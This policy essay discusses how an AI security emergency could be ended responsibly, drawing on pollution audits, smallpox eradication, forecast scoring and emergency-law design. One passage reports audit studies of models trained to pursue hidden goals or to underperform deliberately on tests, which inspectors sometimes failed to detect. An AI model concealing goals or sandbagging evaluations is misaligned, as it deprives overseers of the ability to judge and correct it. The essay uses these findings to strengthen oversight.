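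Politicians often like to announce success. On 1 May 2003, President Bush said in front of a banner reading "Mission Accomplished" that major combat operations in Iraq had ended, but the fighting went on for years. A president who wanted American AI companies to move fast would have a similar reason to announce that AI was safe, whatever the experts thought. For the next few years, a premature all-clear from Washington seems more likely than an emergency that is never declared over.

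Companies would press for an all-clear as well, because restrictions cost them money. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows that such pressure can counter officials' caution. Its officials get much more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, so they have the same reason for caution as an official deciding whether to end an alert. Yet in recent years the agency has approved around 50 new drugs a year. Each application comes from a company that wants an answer, and since 1992 companies have paid fees in return for targets on how quickly the agency decides.

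The comparison with the FDA is imperfect because the FDA approves one product for particular uses and can withdraw it later, whereas nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Officials would have good reason to accept much less risk when deciding whether to approve a superintelligence. But they could approve many of the less dangerous AI systems one at a time, without ever declaring AI as a whole safe.

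These replies make a permanent emergency less likely, but the pressure behind them could also lead a security body to recklessly declare the danger over. Useful remedies therefore have to make the body's judgement more accurate, not just more reassuring.

### Paying and testing the inspectors

One remedy is to pay the certifier the same amount whatever its answer. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just within the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to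 report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and their factories cut pollution.

The auditors in Gujarat had been understating a danger, but fixed pay and random checks should also help against overstatement. These measures would do less to address fear of blame, which doesn't depend on fees, or the tendency of worried people to apply for jobs in AI safety. Random assignment would also be harder because there are far fewer qualified AI inspectors than there were auditors in Gujarat.

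Another remedy is to set the criteria for declaring the danger over before anyone knows the results. For smallpox, the World Health Organization required at least two years without a case and a search good enough to have found one. Independent commissions checked the evidence country by country, and in 1980 the organisation declared the disease eradicated. It ended the programme even though it had staff and money devoted to smallpox.

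Smallpox was an unusually easy case, because nearly everyone who caught it had visible symptoms and the virus did not infect animals. AI systems change so quickly that a test chosen today could be useless in two years. A sensible rule might therefore specify how good the tests must be and let inspectors choose them. For example, officials could promise to lift a restriction after a set number of clean inspections by teams that can find at least 90 per cent of known dangers.

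Researchers can estimate that percentage by hiding a danger on purpose. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Later that year, researchers at the AI Security Institute tried a harder version with five models, and the inspectors could not reliably tell which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests.

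These results come from a handful of models with deliberately planted dangers, so they do not establish how often inspectors would find a natural one. But they are the right kind of evidence. If a security body says that its tests could not have found a danger, outsiders can ask how well those tests detected planted ones. They can ask the same question when a company says that clean tests prove its model is safe.

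### Dissents and scored forecasts

Publishing dissents would allow a body to declare the danger over without unanimous agreement. Officials who disagreed could protect themselves by saying so in public, and would have less reason to block the majority. Readers could also see whether the same experts objected every year and whether their reasons had changed. But dissents are only useful if people see them, and the Bush administration published part of the Iraq estimate without most of its caveats. A law could require that dissents appear with the main finding.

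An AI security body could also publish numerical forecasts and let somebody else score them. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose certain events happen 5 per cent of the time. Over enough forecasts, a forecaster who always says 5 per cent will average about 0.0475, while one who exaggerates the risk by always saying 20 per cent will average about 0.07.

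Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so the body would have to forecast smaller events, such as how many AI agents will break into outside computers in the next year. A good record on those events would not prove its estimates of larger dangers right. But a body that had consistently overestimated the smaller dangers would deserve less trust on the larger ones, and one that had underestimated them should not be the one to declare the danger over.

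### Emergencies that need a growing majority

Shea's *Living in a perpetual state of emergency* lists the conditions that democracies usually put on emergency powers: the measures should be proportionate, last for a limited time and come under parliamentary review. Expiry dates alone are a weak safeguard. Under a US law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later.

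The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger rule in 2004. The executive alone could declare an emergency for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend it for two months, but the next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Eventually just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency by voting against an extension. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 per cent.

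Under Ackerman's rule, a small group could end the regime but could not prolong it, which is the reverse of the veto that worries Hanson. The rule also reduces the security body's influence, because the body would have to persuade even the government's opponents that the danger remained.

However, the rule would be dangerous if it covered everything. Ackerman designed it for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when a country that lets its detention powers lapse too soon can vote for them again. It might not get that second chance if it let a ban on superintelligence lapse too soon. A fifth of a legislature is also small enough for rich companies to win over. It would be safer to apply the rising majorities to exceptional powers, such as secret surveillance or seizing computers, and to put lasting safeguards into ordinary laws that a simple majority can repeal. The risk of this division is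 that a government can use ordinary law to keep powers that had been acceptable only in an emergency, as France's did.

### Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, AI companies promised to let outsiders see more of their work. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

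The law demands less. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models' most serious risks, but it does not require them to use any. The European Union's voluntary code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it generally have to let independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

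Evaluators working inside a company could make inspections much more informative, since the team that failed in Anthropic's exercise was the one with the least access. In the simple example, suppose better access raised the chance of finding a danger from 50 per cent to 75. The official with the 1 per cent threshold would then declare safety in year three instead of year five, and the official with the 0.1 per cent threshold in year four instead of year eight. If the danger was real, the inspectors would also probably find it sooner.

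Much depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting for it. It approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. An evaluator who works in an AI company's offices and may hope for a job there could become too lenient without noticing. Governments could make the opposite mistake by picking evaluators who already expect to find danger, much as the Ford administration did with Team B.

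Ending an AI emergency would also require someone to decide how small the remaining danger must be before people may take an irreversible step. Auditors can report whether a company followed its own safety procedures, and embedded evaluators can report what they found in its models, but neither can make that decision. Legislators would have to make it, and they would find it easier to agree on a threshold before they knew which companies it would hold back.
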